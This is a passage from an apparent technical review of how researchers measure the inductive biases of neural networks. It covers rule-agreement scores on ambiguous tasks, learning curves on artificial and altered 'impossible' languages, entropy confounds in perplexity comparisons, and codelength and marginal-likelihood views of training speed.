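Wilson and Frank next tried to induce a hierarchical bias with richer training data, using 40 palindromes of length 3 to 11, such as abababa. A rule that picks a fixed position no longer fits this data, but the middle letter is still the rarer one whenever a string contains both letters. In the test strings, such as babab, the middle letter is the more common one.

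When all lengths were equally frequent, every Transformer followed the counting rule perfectly. The other architectures had an FPA of zero for both rules, although their proportions of agreement favored counting. Wilson and Frank then made short strings more frequent, in the proportions that a recursive grammar would produce. With this change, the proportions of agreement for the CNNs and LSTMs favored the hierarchical rule, but their FPA was still zero for both rules and did not show the shift.

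Wilson and Frank also added brackets to mark the nesting, which turns babab into [b[a[b]a]b]. With more short strings in the training data, the brackets reduced the Transformers' FPA for counting from 0.95 to 0.18. But they describe the counting bias as only somewhat weaker when measured by the proportion of agreement. Their description of the test set allows 60 strings. If errors were independent, a network would need to match the counting rule on 99.9% of strings for an FPA of 0.95, and on about 97% for an FPA of 0.18. AFPA drop this large can therefore result from a change of about three percentage points in agreement on individual strings.

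The brackets made the CNNs look hierarchical, with FPAs of 0.74 and 0.55 on the two kinds of training data. But a reviewer pointed out that a network can now find the middle letter by looking for the one directly between an opening and a closing bracket, without processing the nesting.

Even without brackets, the rule "output the letter with the odd count" also gives the hierarchical answer on every training and test string. Every letter to the left of the middle has a matching letter on the right, so the middle letter always occurs an odd number of times and the other letter an even number. Networks may well not learn this rule, but their answers on these strings can't exclude it.

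### A test set that shrinks

The composition task has a different problem. Its original test set shrank from 34 inputs to 16 and then 4 as M, the number of "thrice" inputs in the training data, rose from 6 to 24 and then 36.

Perfect agreement is easier to reach on fewer inputs. Suppose a network matches a rule on each input independently with probability 0.93. It then matches all 34 inputs with probability 0.08, all 16 with probability 0.31 and all 4 with probability 0.75. Its FPA would rise steeply as the number of inputs fell, even if its agreement rate on each input stayed the same.

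Codelength totals also depend on the size of the test set, but dividing by the number of outputs roughly corrects for this. The averages below come from the totals Kharitonov and Chaabouni published.

| | M = 6 | M = 24 | M = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | 34 | 16 | 4 |
| CNN, composition: FPA | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| CNN, composition: nats per output | 3.87 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Transformer, memorization: FPA | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
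| Transformer, memorization: nats per output | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.59 |

The CNNs did shift toward composition, since their codelength per output fell by a factor of about ten. The Transformers' FPA for memorization seems to rise just as much, but their codelength per output barely changes, so their apparent shift is probably due largely to the shrinking test set. The study's appendix also contradicts the 0.82 value. The per-output averages aren't fully comparable, because a longer test set gives the learner more chances to retrain.

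Wilson and Frank removed the confound by using 100 input symbols instead of 40 and testing every network on the same fifty or so "thrice" inputs. Of the 1,200 networks they trained, only three, all CNNs, were consistent across the whole test. One followed the composition rule, and the other two produced three copies of a wrong symbol.

The larger test set could explain much of this drop. By the same calculation as before, a CNN with an FPA of 0.75 on four inputs would have about 0.03 on fifty. But the new design also changed the training data. At M = 36, networks saw 36% of the symbols with "thrice", down from 90%. Retesting the original networks on random sets of four inputs would have isolated the effect of test size, at least for the smaller values of M.

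### Responses that fit neither rule

Wilson and Frank sorted the answers in the composition task into 22 patterns that cover every arrangement of one to three symbols. In these patterns, A is the right output symbol for the input and B is any wrong symbol. The composition rule gives AAA, the memorization rule gives A, and BBB is three copies of the same wrong symbol.

With M = 6, the LSTMs produced BBB most often. As M grew, they produced more ABB, and at M = 36 the LSTMs with attention produced BBB and ABB about equally often. The Transformers produced A and a single wrong symbol about equally often at M = 6, but with more examples BBB became about as common as A. Only the CNNs moved toward AAA, which became their most common response.

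In multi-symbol answers, between 97.6% and 99.9% of the wrong symbols were ones that the network had seen with "thrice" during training. A network that answers BBB seems to have learned that "thrice" calls for three symbols from that set, but not that the input determines which one. A comparison between A and AAA has no separate category for this partial learning.

Wilson and Frank count ABB as compositional in a broad sense, because "thrice" could mean "write the right symbol, then two fixed others". That interpretation is doubtful because the other two symbols weren't fixed. They found no tendency for a network to reuse the same wrong symbols from one answer to the next.

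The proportions for A and AAA alone mostly agreed with the earlier codelengths. The exception is the LSTM with attention at M = 36, where codelength had slightly favored composition but the new test showed more memorization. The difference may come from the new training data or from the way codelength scores a sequence. A network that predicts a three-symbol output gives a high probability to the end marker after the third symbol, which shortens the code for AAA even if the network would have produced the wrong symbols.

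Partial scores also helped on SCAN, the benchmark of commands and actions. Wilson and Frank included "jump" in combinations during training, but never with "twice" or "thrice" modifying it. All four architectures then handled most of the held-out commands. They tended to do worse when "jump" came directly before "twice" or "thrice" than when other words came between them, even though the direct combination is simpler. Wilson and Frank suggest that the networks depended on which pairs of neighboring words had occurred in training.

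### What an intermediate score can mean

An agreement score of 0.55 with a rule can mean that a network weakly prefers that rule or that it consistently uses another one. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. The training data fit both a nesting rule, under which every closing parenthesis needs an earlier partner, and an equal-count rule, which only checks that there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The 1,000 strings used to distinguish the rules had equal numbers of each in the wrong order, so only the equal-count rule accepts them.

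Eighteen networks agreed with nesting on about 55% of these strings. Li and colleagues compared the networks' answers string by string and found that these eighteen gave almost identical answers. They accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening parenthesis, and about 55% of the test strings began with a closing one.

A researcher who listed only rules that fit the training data would have missed the first-symbol rule, because it wrongly accepts half of the invalid training strings. The eighteen networks applied this rule only to strings unlike those in training, and they classified at least 99% of new strings of the training kind correctly. All eighteen had a single layer and were trained without weight decay.

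FPA misses networks that follow a rule on most strings but not all. In the same data, only three networks followed the nesting rule on every disambiguating string, but 28 followed it on at least 90%. Sixty-six followed the equal-count rule on every string. All the LSTMs trained on the task agreed with nesting on more than 60% of the strings, although a general tendency to answer "invalid" would also raise that score.

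*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reuses the parentheses task to change which rule networks learn. Wang and Murfet adjust the training data to make the unwanted solution more complex, as measured by how tightly the loss constrains the network's weights around it. Their theory predicts that Bayesian learning favors the less complex of two solutions with equal training loss. They report that the adjustments shift the proportions of networks that follow nesting and equal counting. But like a codelength comparison, the prediction covers only the solutions that a researcher has identified. The first-symbol networks also classify the training data almost perfectly, so a fall in the proportion of networks that follow equal counting need not be matched by a rise in the proportion that follow nesting.

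Averaging across seeds can also make strong preferences look weak. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 Transformers per setting on question formation. With three layers, the networks clustered around 70% agreement with the hierarchical rule. With six layers, most reached 100% and some scored 0%, so a mean could suggest partial agreement that few individual networks showed. The split remained when they measured log loss, so graded scores based on probabilities also need to be plotted for individual seeds.

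Agreement scores can also depend on when they are measured. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tests every 2,000 training steps showed that runs with intermediate final scores tended to swing between high and low agreement with the hierarchical rule. Their final scores therefore partly reflect when training stopped. Only scores from several points in training can distinguish a network that holds steady at 70% agreement from one that is still switching between rules.

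## Learning speed of artificial and impossible languages

A network's accuracy at several points in training can be evidence of its biases. In *Word-order biases in deep-agent emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) taught LSTMs small artificial languages and recorded test accuracy by epoch, assuming that a network learns an easier language faster. But each language is a different data set, and a language can look harder to learn than it is if its data set contains more randomness than the others.

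### Languages for describing a path

The languages describe paths on a grid. A path has up to five segments, each of one to three steps in one direction. An utterance has one phrase per segment, such as "left 2" for two steps to the left. In the forward language, the phrases follow the order of the path, as in "left 2 right 1 up 3". The backward language reverses them ("up 3 right 1 left 2"), three other languages each use an arbitrary fixed order, and a free-order language allows any order. Each language also has a version with markers, such as "first left 2 second right 1 third up 3". A listener needs the markers only if the order is free.

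Each network learned to turn paths into utterances (speaking) and utterances into paths (listening). The networks trained on 80% of the 88,572 possible paths, with five random seeds per language. When speaking, a network's output counted as correct if it matched any utterance the language allows for that path.

Without attention, the networks learned the backward language fastest, both as speakers and as listeners. The forward language was easier than the arbitrary orders only in speaking. Chaabouni and colleagues relate the backward language's advantage to an older finding that recurrent networks translate better when the source sentence is reversed, because reversal introduces some shorter dependencies and makes training easier.

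With attention, accuracy rose to nearly 100% so fast that the languages differed little. The exception was listening to the free-order language without markers, where no learner could be accurate because most utterances fit several paths. In the first epochs, speakers with attention were fastest on the forward language and slowest on the arbitrary orders without markers, while listeners were again fastest on the backward language. Markers slowed the speakers on the forward and backward languages but helped the listeners on the backward one. A language can therefore be easier for the same network in one direction, speaking or listening, than in the other.

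An epoch is also a coarse unit here. With about 70,900 training paths and batches of 16 or 32, one epoch is roughly 2,200 to 4,400 gradient steps. If a network learns most of a language in its first few epochs, the curve has only a few points where a difference could appear.

A second experiment used only three-segment paths and compared a local language with a long-distance one. The long-distance language lets one phrase wrap around another, as in "first left second right second 1 first 2 third up third 3". Networks learned the local language faster. But the local language has 48 possible utterances per path, while the long-distance language has those 48 plus 96 more, so the long-distance language might be harder because there is more to learn. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore built control languages with 24 utterance patterns each. The advantage for the local language was even clearer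 with these controls.

### Iterated learning

In the paper's second measure, a trained parent network samples utterances for every path using its own output probabilities, and a child network learns to speak and listen from them. The child then becomes the next parent, and the process repeats for ten generations. This measure covers only networks with attention, because the others learned too slowly. A child can score perfectly and still use the allowed utterances in different proportions from its parent. If the proportions keep shifting in one direction over the generations, the shift indicates a bias.

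The two measures match for distance. The first speaker trained on equal numbers of local and long-distance utterances, and later generations came to produce mostly local ones. However, test accuracy fell from 99.99% to 79.38% over the four generations plotted for one representative seed, so the language became less reliable as it changed. The measures match less closely for fixed orders. Over ten generations, speaking accuracy fell least for the forward language without markers, which was the fastest to learn, and most for the arbitrary orders without markers, which were the slowest.

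Differences in learning speed did not always lead to differences over the generations. Speakers learned the forward and backward languages faster without markers, but the number of markers stayed constant. Listening accuracy also stayed perfect for every fixed-order language, although the learning curves for listening had differed.

In the free-order language with markers, a five-segment path has 120 possible phrase orders, but no network in the last generation used more than ten, even though speaking accuracy was still 99.82%. This overstates the loss of variety if the researchers counted only each network's most probable utterance, because one order could be only slightly more probable than the others each time. The surviving orders depended on the seed and weren't necessarily forward, although the forward language had been the fastest to learn. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that networks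 with attention learn any fixed order so quickly that chance determines which one becomes dominant.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how much variation each language allows. Iterated learning mostly amplifies differences already in the parent's utterances. In a fixed-order language with markers, every utterance has all its markers, so a child that copies its parent well has no examples without them. In the free-order language, 120 orders are equally correct, and a small initial preference for some of them can grow. This makes iterated learning similar to a test of behavior under ambiguity.

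### Altered versions of English

Researchers later used learning curves as evidence in a dispute about human language. In a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, Noam Chomsky and two coauthors claimed that large language models can't distinguish between languages that humans could learn and languages that they couldn't. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission* by altering the sentences of BabyLM, an English corpus with roughly as many words as a child might hear. They trained GPT-2 small, a Transformer language model with about 117 million parameters, from scratch on each version with five random seeds.

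They compared the versions by perplexity on 10,000 test sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token (a word or word piece). For example, a perplexity of 20 corresponds to a loss of 3.0 nats per token.

After about 500 gradient steps, the versions were clearly ranked by perplexity. It was highest when every sentence had its own random shuffle, followed by one fixed shuffle for each sentence length, then shuffles within windows of ten, five and three tokens. Unaltered English had the lowest perplexity throughout. Reversing all or part of each sentence made a much smaller difference.

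Other versions replaced the ending of each present-tense verb with a marker for singular or plural. The control put the marker right after the verb, and the altered versions put it four tokens or four words later. Perplexity was almost the same in all three, as expected, because few tokens are markers. If one token in twenty is a marker, an extra nat of loss on each marker raises the average loss by only 0.05 nats. Kallini and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on the markers alone, and GPT-2 predicted them best in the control.

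### Replications with opposite results

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, first reproduced the ranking exactly on a smaller English corpus. They then trained GPT-2 small, with three seeds, on translations of the same text into twelve languages and on several shuffled and reversed versions of each. In eleven languages, the natural version had a lower mean perplexity than every altered version at every checkpoint. In Italian, swapping neighboring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference wasn't significant. For some languages, including French and Portuguese, the gaps shrank or lost significance later in training.

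Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no consistent advantage for natural languages over altered ones. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of nine languages, and on six altered versions of each language's text. The natural version had the lower average perplexity in 28 of the 54 pairs, about what chance would give (p = 0.892).

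The total combines alterations with different results. Swapping neighboring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder. Full reversal and switching the first and third tokens of each sentence each made only two harder. These two alterations may have little true effect, since the switch moves just two tokens per sentence and reversal also had little effect in the study by Kallini and colleagues. If so, the direction of the measured differences may be close to random. For the other three alterations, the altered language was harder in 16 of 27 pairs, which is still weak support for a bias toward natural languages.

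The scoring may also have contributed. Ziv and colleagues average the raw difference in perplexity over training. A 5% gap is 50 points at a perplexity of 1,000 but 1.5 points at 30, so the first few checkpoints, when perplexity is highest, can determine the sign of the average. They also seem to have trained each of the 81 versions only once, since they report about one hour per run and about 81 GPU hours in total. If so, we can't estimate how much the sign varies between seeds.

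These points don't fully explain the conflict, because Ziv and colleagues also used the fixed shuffle by sentence length, which the other two studies found much harder than natural text. Ziv and colleagues list several differences in setup, including a tokenizer that splits text only at spaces and a different training schedule, and argue that a sound measure of ease shouldn't depend on such details. However, an inductive bias belongs to the learner, including its training procedure, so some dependence is expected. This dependence is a more serious problem for claims about GPT-2 in general, which would need results from several training procedures.

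In a smaller experiment in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 small again did better on natural text, with a final loss of 0.83 compared with 1.81 on a reversed version. But each condition was run only once, and the gap is far larger than the one Kallini and colleagues found for reversal.

### Loss that no learner can avoid

A learner's expected log loss has two parts:

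$$\text{expected log loss} = H + D$$

A network's expected loss on a language is the sum of two terms, H and D. H is the entropy of the language, the loss that would remain even if the network predicted the true probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from errors in the network's probabilities. Only D depends on how well the network has learned, so when two languages have different entropies, the one with the higher loss or longer codelength may not be harder to learn.

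The random shuffle's top place in the ranking doesn't show that it was the hardest language for GPT-2 to learn. A sentence of ten different tokens has 3,628,800 possible orders, all equally likely after shuffling. Even a model that had learned the shuffled language perfectly would have a loss of ln 3,628,800 = 15.1 nats from the order alone, or about 1.5 nats per token. In ordinary English, the order adds much less loss, because grammar and meaning rule out most arrangements of the same words.

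Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, explain which alterations avoid this problem. If each sentence has one altered version that no other sentence shares, each altered sentence is exactly as probable as the original, so the entropy is the same. If the alteration also preserves the number of tokens, the entropy per token is the same too.

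| Alteration | Entropy compared with its control |
|---|---|
| Full reversal | Same |
| Shuffle within fixed windows | Same |
| One fixed shuffle per sentence length | Same |
| Partial reversal after a randomly placed marker | Same, if the control has the marker too |
| New random shuffle for each sentence | Higher |
| Every noun phrase put into one standard order | Usually lower |

Kallini and colleagues put the random marker into the control for this reason. Most of their ranking holds despite the objection, because the fixed and window shuffles have the same entropy as English and were still harder for GPT-2 to learn.

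The last row comes from another experiment by Yang and colleagues, who put determiners, numbers, adjectives and nouns into one fixed order in all noun phrases. This lowered perplexity in all four languages tested, even when no known language uses that order. Perplexity also fell when they imposed the usual English order on English, which removes exceptions such as "a beautiful five days". They recognize that lower entropy could explain the result, so they also checked how often each network gave a sentence a higher probability in its own training order than in the other order. By this score, networks trained on natural text did better than those trained on the two orders that no known language uses.

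Comparisons between natural languages are also hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues found that natural Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English shuffled in windows of three, and Ziv and colleagues found more variation between languages than between versions of one language. Parallel translations control for content, but a Russian text may still differ from its English translation in entropy per token.

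### What predicts the remaining differences

Someya and colleagues tested whether local entropy, the uncertainty about the next token when only the last few tokens are known, predicts how hard a language is. They made 124 corpora with the same total entropy from about 200,000 English sentences, and trained LSTMs and small Transformers on each with five seeds. With three tokens of context, local entropy was 2.92 for English, 2.98 for reversed English and 4.60 for the fixed shuffle by sentence length. Local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variance in test loss for both architectures. This result also fits the small effect of reversal, since neighboring tokens predict each other almost as well backward as forward.

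Shuffling breaks up phrases as well as local patterns, so these corpora can't show which of the two matters. Someya and colleagues therefore also generated strings from 225 random automata, simple machines that move between states and emit symbols with known probabilities. These strings have no grammatical phrases. Their entropy can be calculated exactly, and subtracting it from the loss leaves only D. Networks again did worse when local entropy was higher. The researchers stress that both results are correlations.

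Subtracting entropy also changes how to interpret a study of larger models. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters on the altered versions of BabyLM. They report perplexity gaps as percentages, some of which the table converts to extra nats per token by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the altered version's perplexity to its control's.

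| Model | Random shuffle | Fixed shuffle by length | Partial reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Jia and colleagues attribute the persistent gap for random shuffles to the loss of meaning, but entropy is a simpler explanation. As a model improves on both versions, D shrinks and the gap approaches the difference in entropy, H, which is above zero for the random shuffle and zero for the other two alterations. Entropy can't explain why the gap is half as large for Qwen as for Llama, but the two families split text into tokens differently, so comparisons within a family are safer.

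Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models can master impossible languages. But the Llama and Qwen models had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text before they saw any altered sentences. The small gaps between their results on natural and impossible languages may reflect how well they adapt existing knowledge to a new word order, rather than the bias of an untrained network. Training models of several sizes from scratch on the same corpora would separate these two effects.

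### Counting or distance

Two languages with equal entropy can still differ in more than the rule of interest. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects to the comparison between the verb-marker languages. Linguists consider counting rules impossible because human languages relate distant words by phrase structure and never by counting. But the control puts the marker next to the verb, so it differs from the counting version in distance as well as in the type of rule.

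The long-distance results from the navigation languages strengthen this objection, because networks learned local constructions faster there with no counting involved. Hunter proposes a control whose marker is also away from the verb, but in a position defined by phrase structure, such as the end of the direct object. The comparison would then be between "He clean the bookshelf S with glee" and "He clean the bookshelf with glee S", where S is the singular marker. He notes that building such a corpus automatically would be difficult, since linguists disagree about the structure of some sentences.

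Others dispute what the experiments imply about people. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking of impossible languages arbitrary because it lacks a measure of how far each one is from a possible language. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that networks cannot be models of human learning because they learned several impossible languages easily. In reply, coauthors of Kallini and colleagues point out in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that people in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian. They prefer to ask what the pattern of successes and failures reveals about the biases that help with language. Learning curves are better suited to that question, provided the languages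 have equal entropy.

### Accuracy curves compared with codelength

Kharitonov and Chaabouni largely avoided the entropy problem by comparing deterministic rules on the same inputs, which made the unavoidable loss zero under each rule. For languages with built-in randomness, a researcher has to match the entropies or subtract them. Surplus description length, covered in a later section, subtracts a chosen loss level instead.

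An accuracy curve by epoch, like the agreement scores, doesn't reflect the probability the network gave each answer. It also leaves out any learning before the first test, which comes at the end of the first epoch, after the network has trained on every path in the training set. Codelength includes the loss from the first example onward, so it might have shown differences between the languages that networks with attention learned almost at once.

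Codelength doesn't always reflect how much training a network needs. Suppose a network can learn either of two languages from 1,000 examples, but needs five epochs for one and 200 for the other. If the researcher retrains for long enough at every block, the codelengths may be almost equal even though the accuracy curves are far apart. The preference for backward order in networks without attention could reflect such a difference in training time, since the proposed explanation is that reversal makes training easier. A single training run mixes codelength with the amount of training, and the next section covers when its loss curve yields a codelength. The area under a perplexity curve, which Ziv and colleagues also report, isn't a codelength, because perplexity is exponential in the loss and gives far more weight to early training.

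The two measures also differ in that codelength penalizes free choice of order, while the accuracy test counts any allowed order as correct. A perfect speaker of the free-order language must spread its probability over 120 orders for each five-segment path, which adds ln 120 = 4.79 nats per utterance. About 63,000 training paths have five segments, so the codelength would include some 300,000 nats unrelated to learning. The unavoidable codelength is 3.87 nats per utterance for the local language and 4.97 for the long-distance language. It is the same for both 24-pattern controls, 3.18 nats, so a comparison of codelengths should use the controls.

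## Training speed in one run and codelength from retraining

Measuring codelength usually requires many training runs, while a single run already produces a loss curve. For a learner that updates exactly by Bayes' rule, the area under that curve is the codelength. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) begin with this case in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, then ask how far the result extends to networks trained by gradient descent.

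### A learner for which speed and codelength are equal

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its parameters. After each example it updates this to a posterior, which gives more weight to parameters that predicted the example well. Its next prediction is an average over all parameters, weighted by the posterior. The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the probability that the model gave the whole data set before seeing any of it. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its members, each conditional on the earlier ones, so

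$$-\ln P(D) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(D_i \mid D_{<i})$$

The right side is the prequential codelength. It is also the area under the learner's loss curve, with one new example per step.

Suppose a coin lands heads three times. One learner starts with a uniform prior, under which every bias of the coin is equally likely. Another starts with a Beta(4,1) prior, which puts more weight on coins that mostly land heads.

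| Prior | First head | Second head | Third head | Product | Codelength, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| Beta(4,1) | 4/5 | 5/6 | 6/7 | 4/7 | ln(7/4) = 0.56 |

Lyle and colleagues define training speed as the number of examples a model needs to form an accurate posterior, and conclude that models which train faster have a higher marginal likelihood. The coin example complicates this because both learners update by the same rule, yet the second has a shorter code because it starts from Beta(4,1), the posterior that the uniform learner reaches only after three heads.

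### From exact averages to single training runs

Training a network once gives one set of weights, but the Bayesian prediction averages over many. Lyle and colleagues prove that predicting with one random draw from the posterior lengthens the expected code by the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between successive posteriors. In the coin example with a uniform prior, a learner that draws one bias from its current posterior before each toss has an expected codelength of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 nats, compared with 1.39 for the exact average. The excess shrinks if the learner averages the probabilities from several draws before taking the logarithm.

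Kharitonov and Chaabouni averaged codelengths over seeds. Averaging the seeds' probabilities before computing the codelength would give a code of the same length or shorter, and the difference would be largest where the seeds disagree most. The same applies to any study that uses several seeds.

For linear models, gradient descent can produce draws from the posterior. The researcher draws initial weights from the prior and trains to convergence on the examples so far. Under certain assumptions about noise, the final weights are an exact draw from the posterior. Repeating this after each new example and summing the losses on each next example gives an upper bound on the Bayesian codelength. The same argument applies to networks in the limit of infinite width, because they behave like linear models during training.

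Lyle and colleagues tested the estimates on three model-selection problems. In one, they generated 30 data points with 30 features each, and only the first 15 features carried information about the target. The candidate models used the first 5 features, the first 6, and so on up to all 30. The exact marginal likelihood and all the estimates ranked the model with 15 features highest. They also had the same top-ranked model in the other two problems, choosing the width of the prior and choosing the frequency of features computed from handwritten digits.

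The evidence for ordinary networks is more limited. Lyle and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks of various sizes on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes, and added up each network's training losses over the run. Across ten repetitions, networks with a lower sum also had a lower test loss. They call the correlation strong but show it only in a plot. They also trained a linear layer to combine the networks' outputs, and it gave more weight to the networks with lower test loss.

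Another experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, with the second layer's units divided into groups of ten by the size of their weights to the output. Over ten seeds, a simple classifier using only one group did better when that group had larger weights. These results show that the sum of training losses can help predict performance, but they don't show that it equals a codelength. Lyle (2022) distinguishes these claims in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, describing "marginal likelihood estimators" and, for neural networks, "analogous performance estimators".

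### Where the identity fails

For an exact Bayesian learner like the one predicting coin tosses, the order of the examples doesn't change the total codelength. With a uniform prior, heads, heads, tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails, heads, heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. A network trained by gradient descent generally gives different totals for different orders, so its codelength can't correspond to the marginal likelihood of any single model of that kind.

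The codelength is still valid, because a receiver with the same learner could decode the outputs. But it measures the whole learner, not just a prior over weights, so the same architecture trained with two different optimizers counts as two models. In principle, the codelength should also include the length of the program that specifies the learner, and *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) recommends including it when the learners are very different. When a researcher compares two rules under one learner, this extra length is the same for both and doesn't affect the difference between their codelengths.

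A further problem comes from adding up losses in a way that no longer corresponds to a code. "Training speed" can refer to any of three sums:

| What the researcher adds up | Has the network trained on the example before? | Is the sum a codelength? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each new example, after full retraining on the earlier ones | No | Yes |
| Loss on each new batch in a single pass | No | Yes, for a learner that updates once per batch |
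| Training loss over repeated epochs | Yes, after the first epoch | No |

Randomly assigned labels show how the third sum differs from the other two. With ten equally likely classes, no learner can expect a loss below ln 10 = 2.30 nats on a new label. A large enough network can still memorize its training labels over repeated epochs, so its training loss falls toward zero. If it memorizes them in few epochs, the third sum will be low even though there is no rule to learn.

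Lyle and colleagues trained their FashionMNIST networks to convergence, so their sums probably include repeated epochs. They conjecture that the sum still predicts test performance because the training loss falls faster when an update on one batch also helps on others. This is plausible when the data have a rule to find, but the argument differs from the Bayesian identity.

The single-pass sum is a true codelength, but the learner gets only one update from each batch, so a rule that takes many updates to learn will have a long code even if a few examples would be enough to identify it.

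### Few examples but many steps

This difference is largest in delayed generalization, often called grokking. A network fits its training examples early but fails on held-out inputs for a long time before its held-out accuracy rises, with no new data. Small Transformers trained on part of an arithmetic table are a standard example.

The table for addition modulo 97 has 97² = 9,409 entries. A learner that gives all 97 answers equal probability needs ln 97 = 4.57 nats per entry, or about 43,000 nats for the whole table. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a network memorizes any training set within 1,000 gradient steps, and that it can learn the rule from 4,000 entries, but only after 100,000 steps.

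If the researcher retrains for 100,000 steps each time, the first 4,000 answers take about 18,300 nats to encode at the equal-probability rate, and the rest take almost none. If each retraining stops at 1,000 steps, the network has only memorized the earlier entries, and the total is at least 43,000 nats unless memorization helps with new entries. The total will probably be higher, because a network that has memorized its training set often gives confident wrong answers. A single pass with one step per entry has the same problem, since it ends after 9,409 steps. The training loss, though, falls quickly in every run.

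The stopping point can reverse a comparison between two rules if one needs fewer examples but more steps than the other. Training to convergence doesn't solve this problem, because the training loss may converge long before the held-out loss changes. The researcher also can't choose the stopping point by looking at the next outputs, because the receiver doesn't have them yet. The researcher can hold out some of the outputs already sent, but the loss on those may also stay flat for tens of thousands of steps.

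Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained for 3,000 steps at every block. Their codelengths therefore measure how many examples a learner needs to learn a rule when it has 3,000 steps to use them. Repeating the calculation with 1,000 and 10,000 steps would show whether any of their rankings depend on the number of steps. The same check would help with the language experiments that recorded accuracy by epoch.

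### Continued training or retraining

Retraining from scratch discards everything the network has learned. Bornschein and colleagues compared it with two methods that keep training the same network. In the first, they cut the data into growing blocks and, at each boundary, trained the network further on all the data so far. In the second, the network predicted each small batch, trained on it, and then trained on a selection of earlier examples before moving on. With this replay, each example can contribute to many updates, unlike in a plain single pass. The sum of the prediction losses is still a codelength, because the network predicts each output before training on it.

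For each method, Bornschein and colleagues ran 250 experiments with random settings on each of three image data sets, and 100 on the much larger ImageNet. Computation varied by a factor of about 100. Continued training with replay gave the shortest codes at almost every level of computation. The exception was CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, where retraining from scratch gave shorter codes when computation was plentiful.

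They suspect a known problem with warm starts. A network trained first on part of the data and then on all of it often generalizes worse than one trained on all of it from the beginning, even when all the data comes from the same source. Their CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation. One architecture had a test error of 32.0% after continued training and 28.1% after conventional training on the full set. On CIFAR-10 the same architecture did better with continued training (5.8% against 6.9%), so the severity of the problem varies.

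Bornschein and colleagues also report much shorter codes than earlier work: 22,100 nats for CIFAR-10, down from 31,400, and 2.21 million for ImageNet, down from 3.32 million. Continued training doesn't explain all of the reduction. When they removed three added techniques from the CIFAR-10 learner, its codelength rose to 32,400 nats, slightly above the older figure. Rescaling the weights of the convolutional layers accounted for most of the difference. The other two techniques prevent overconfident predictions, which log loss penalizes heavily. Changing the learner can therefore shorten a codelength by almost 30% with the same labels.

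The shortest code isn't necessarily the best measure for comparing rules. Suppose a network trained on ambiguous data has settled on rule A. If it continues from those weights, it has to unlearn A before it can follow B. If it restarts from its initial weights, it sees the ambiguous and disambiguating examples together and may never settle on A. Continued training would make B look harder than retraining does. Neither result is wrong, but continued training includes the difficulty of switching, while retraining is closer to measuring how readily a new learner picks up B from the combined data. Running both on the four ambiguous tasks would show how large the difference is.

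### When the first examples decide the total

In the coin example, the Beta(4,1) learner's advantage is 0.83 nats, and 0.47 of this comes from the first toss, before either learner has learned anything. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) object in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that early terms count as much as late ones, even though they may be weak evidence of how well the model will predict once it has seen all the data.

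In Lotfi and colleagues' simplest counterexample, two models estimate the mean of a normal distribution. One has a vague prior, so it predicts the first points badly but soon finds the right value. The other has a narrow prior around a wrong value and continues to fit poorly. The first model trains faster, in the sense that it needs fewer examples to form an accurate posterior, but it has the lower marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues say that Lyle and colleagues' claim seems to assume that all models start with the same loss on the first example.

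Another counterexample uses curves made of sine and cosine waves. The true curve has waves of nine frequencies, and the researchers sampled 100 noisy points from it. A model with all nine frequencies predicts new points better than a model with three once it has seen more than 50. Even so, the log marginal likelihood is 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger one, where higher is better, and the smaller model stays ahead until there are 297 points. (These values can be positive because the model assigns a probability density to a continuous quantity.)

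Lotfi and colleagues propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first part of the sum:

$$\ln P(D_{\geq m} \mid D_{<m}) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \ln P(D_i \mid D_{<i})$$

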